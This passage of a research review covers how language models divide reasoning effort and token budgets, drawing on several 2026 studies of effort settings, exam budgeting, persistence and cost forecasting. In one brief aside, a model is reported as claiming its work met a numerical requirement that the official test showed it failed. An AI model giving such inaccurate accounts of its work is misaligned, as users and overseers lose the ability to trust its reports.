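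Sun and colleagues tested eight models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The models answered 30 competition mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions, and worked as agents on 89 command-line tasks and 44 software repairs. The researchers first let the models read each task and choose their own setting, with instructions to pick the lowest one that would work. This had no consistent advantage over choosing settings at random.

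They then tried a rule: start at the lowest effort, check the result, and if it is wrong, start again at the highest effort. On every set of tasks, this rule solved at least as many tasks as using the highest effort every time. On the command-line tasks, it raised Kimi K3's success rate from 73.0 to 84.3 percent and cut its costs by 30.5 percent. It raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 76.1 to 83.0 percent and cut its costs by 8.7 percent. But costs on those tasks rose for four of the eight models, including an 88 percent increase for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

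We can work out when the rule saves money. If a low-effort attempt costs *l*, a high-effort attempt costs *h* however the first attempt went, and the low-effort attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the rule costs *l* + (1 − *p*)*h* on average. This is less than *h* when

*l* < *ph*.

If a low-effort attempt costs $1 and a high-effort one costs $4, trying the low-effort one first saves money on average only if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. Similarly, a quick filter for options saves time only if it rules out enough of them to make up for the time it takes to run.

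Part of the improvement in success comes from having a second try at all. Sun and colleagues checked this with 113 longer programming tasks, which the models had attempted four times at each setting. For GPT-5.6-sol, the results were:

| Effort on first try, then on second try if needed | Success | Average cost | Cost per extra success, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 59.6% | $1.69 | |
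| Low, very high | 76.8% | $3.80 | about $12 |
| Very high, very high | 79.9% | $6.04 | about $73 |

If a success is worth $30, the agent should use low effort on the first attempt and very high effort on the second. If it is worth $200, the agent should use very high effort on both. The user still has to know what a success is worth, but she no longer needs to know how hard the task is.

Simon's house seller also starts without knowing what offers to expect, and changes his standard when he fails. Both he and the agent need a way to tell whether a result is good enough. The agent in the study had a reliable external check, and its own checks would have been a poor substitute. In one task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its work met a numerical requirement, but the official test showed that it did not. The low-effort attempt passed.

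The rule also assumes that a failed attempt does no damage beyond its cost. In Barkan and colleagues' contracts, each failure cost a dollar and the agent could not try again, so it had to forecast whether it would succeed before accepting.

An agent could judge its own costs correctly and still choose badly for its user if it ignored the user's waiting time. Sun and colleagues valued that time at $33.54 an hour, the average American wage. For GPT-5.6-terra on the command-line tasks, starting low reduced the bill by 4.8 percent and the total cost, including waiting time, by 19.5 percent.

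### Dividing thought among several questions

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how models divide a limited token budget among exam questions, much as a student divides her time. Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions with stated point values, and one budget covered them all. The model could answer in any order and skip any question.

Suppose a model has 3,000 tokens to answer three questions. The first is worth 4 points and takes 2,500 tokens, the second is worth 6 and takes 1,000, and the third is worth 10 and takes 2,000. If the model works through them in order, it gets 4 points and runs out of tokens during the second question. If it skips the first question, it can answer the other two and get 16 points.

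The seven models, all from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, mostly answered questions in the order the exam listed them. The correlation between the exam's order and the order the models worked in was 0.68, where 1 means the two are identical. In exams with 20 questions, the models put much less work into later questions (a correlation of −0.48) but hardly more into valuable ones (0.11). The five smaller models made a serious attempt at 80 percent of the questions in the shortest exams but only 40 percent in the longest.

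Fan and colleagues also measured how many tokens each model needed for each question separately, and ranked the questions by points per token. In ten-question exams with random point values, the questions a model worked on overlapped with the top-ranked ones no more than a random selection would have. On average, 32 percent of a model's reasoning went to questions it had failed even when given about 40,000 tokens for each one alone.

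When the hardest questions came first and were worth the least, the two strongest models still worked in order, and they scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the same questions came in the opposite order. When told to plan how they used the budget, most of the smaller models tried more questions but did not favour valuable ones. In the 20-question exams, all seven models would have done better if someone had split the budget equally and asked each question separately. That comparison slightly exaggerates how much the models lost by dividing tokens badly, because asking questions separately also removes any distraction from the other questions.

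Poor forecasts can explain why a model starts a question it can't finish, but not why it ignores the points stated in the exam. Even without any information about difficulty, a model should at least have started with the questions worth most. The models used the information about points poorly, although they weighed probabilities and payoffs fairly well in the contract experiment. The instructions in that experiment made each model state a probability and then say yes or no, whereas in an exam the model has to recognize without prompting that there is a decision to make about each question. The models seem to be better at judging whether something is worth doing when they are told to than at doing so unprompted.

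### Giving up and carrying on

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, used existing records from three kinds of task to compare how long people and six openly available reasoning models kept working on the same problems. Earlier research found that models write longer reasoning on problems that take people longer, which suggests that both respond to difficulty. But that finding doesn't show what people or models do when they are making no progress.

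On visual puzzles that people solve by editing a grid, successful human attempts took about 27 percent longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle, whereas the models' successful attempts were about 21 percent shorter than their failed ones. Many people who failed had stopped early. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter had a median of 79. The models' failed attempts contained more expressions of hesitation, such as "wait", than successful attempts of similar length.

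The pattern was similar for intuitive questions about physical and social situations. On a test of relations between things, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately, although each model made only five to eight errors.

The records don't show that any one person or model follows these patterns. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between models that solved a puzzle and models that failed it. The human records don't identify the participants, so the human pattern may arise because people who are good at puzzles are also more patient.

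Even if the difference is real, the models may not be making a mistake. Wang explains the difference in terms of the value of computation. A model may keep reasoning because it overestimates how much another step will help. But it may also keep reasoning because nothing in its training penalized long reasoning, in which case even a small chance of success justifies another thousand tokens. A person has other uses for her time. To find out whether the extra reasoning helps, Wang proposes giving a model the same problem under randomly chosen token limits and measuring how often it succeeds at each limit.

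### Supplying the missing probabilities

If agents choose badly because their estimates are poor, they should choose well when given better ones. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested this in *Calibrate-Then-Act* with a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B. In one of their tasks, a variant of Weitzman's boxes, exactly one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can take a box without checking it or check boxes first, but each check multiplies the eventual prize by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

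| | Agreement with the recommended policy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Without the probabilities | 23% | 0.476 |
| With the probabilities, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| With the probabilities and reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| Recommended policy | 100% | 0.649 |

The payoffs are a better guide than the agreement rates, because Ding and colleagues' rule is not always the best one. Under this rule, the agent takes the most likely box once its probability is above γ, and otherwise checks it. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and γ is 0.6. The agent should then check the most likely box, according to the rule. But taking that box at once is worth 0.5, while checking it first and taking the next most likely box if it is empty is worth 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.48.

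The model fell short of the recommended policy by 0.173 without the probabilities and by 0.024 with them, so about six sevenths of the loss came from missing information and the rest from using it imperfectly. The low agreement rate in the first row therefore doesn't indicate bad reasoning, since nobody could choose the right box without the probabilities. The second row shows that the probabilities help only an agent that takes the time to calculate with them.

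Outside such games, someone has to estimate the probabilities. In another task, the model answered 1,000 questions about little-known facts and could search for information first, though this again reduced its reward. It was right 22.6 percent of the time without searching and 57.8 percent of the time with a search. For an average question, searching is worthwhile if γ is above 0.226 / 0.578 = 0.39. For a particular question, the threshold depends on how likely the model is to know the answer.

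The model's confidence differed from its actual success rate by 62 percentage points on average. Ding and colleagues reduced the difference to 3 points by correcting the confidence with a formula based on the model's record on other questions. But when they gave the model the corrected figures, its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

One likely reason is that correcting overconfidence doesn't improve a ranking. A model that gave every question a probability of 0.226 would be right on average, but its estimates wouldn't show which questions to look up. Claude Sonnet 3.5 could profit from accepting fewer contracts only because its estimates already gave some indication of which ones to refuse.

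Probabilities changed the model's behaviour more in a task about reading data files. The agent had to guess a file's format from its name, test its guess, or run its program and see what happened. When Ding and colleagues trained the model with rewards alone, it always tested something before running any code, even when tests had a relatively high cost. When they also gave it probabilities from a small separate program, it adjusted to the costs. Its average reward again rose only slightly, from 0.259 to 0.268.

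### Training a model to skip

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, taught a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to predict the length of its solution before starting a mathematics problem. It had to choose between fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, and more than 512, or else skip the problem. They first trained it on examples labelled with the number of tokens it had used, and labelled problems it had repeatedly failed as ones to skip. They then trained it on sets of three problems with a shared budget, rewarding it only when it answered correctly and had also predicted the solution's length correctly.

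The table gives the average score out of 3 when the harder problems came first.

| Training | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Rewarding correct answers only | **1.19** | 0.68 |
| Predicting costs and skipping | 1.12 | **0.93** |

With a budget of 512 tokens, the model did better than DeepSeek-V3.2, which is over 400 times its size and scored 0.49. But only part of the improvement came from forecasting. With 1,024 tokens, a model that had never learned to predict costs did slightly better than one that had. Learning to predict costs helped when the budget was so tight that one bad choice used up most of it.

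The forecasts were also very rough, with only three levels for how much work a problem would take. That is encouraging for a limited agent, because a rough forecast takes little effort and can still be enough to skip a hopeless problem. The guest might likewise sort invitations into those she can answer at once, those that need an hour of planning, and those she should decline. But to sort them well, she would need a record of earlier invitations, as this model needed its record of solved and failed problems.

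### Choosing experiments and forecasting costs

An agent that does research has to decide which experiments are worth the computing power they use. Ding and colleagues give the example of machine learning, where a researcher can choose between a partial test that uses little computing power and a full training run.

An agent can choose well among experiments without forecasting its own costs accurately, because it only needs to know enough about what each would cost and reveal to rank them. To decide when to stop, or whether to start at all, it needs accurate estimates of the amounts themselves. Suppose three experiments each cost 5 and would bring gains of 6, 4 and 2, but the agent expects gains of 12, 8 and 4. It still starts with the best one, but it then runs the second as well, because it expects a gain of 8 for a cost of 5, and loses 1.

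Language models can rank or perform tasks well and still forecast badly. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked contracts better than chance but expected far too many successes, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed more software repairs than GPT-5.2 but forecast their cost less accurately. The models did not choose experiments in either study. A researcher could test both skills by letting a model choose experiments and asking it, before each one, how much computing power it expects to use, how much it expects to gain, and whether the experiment is worth that much computing power.
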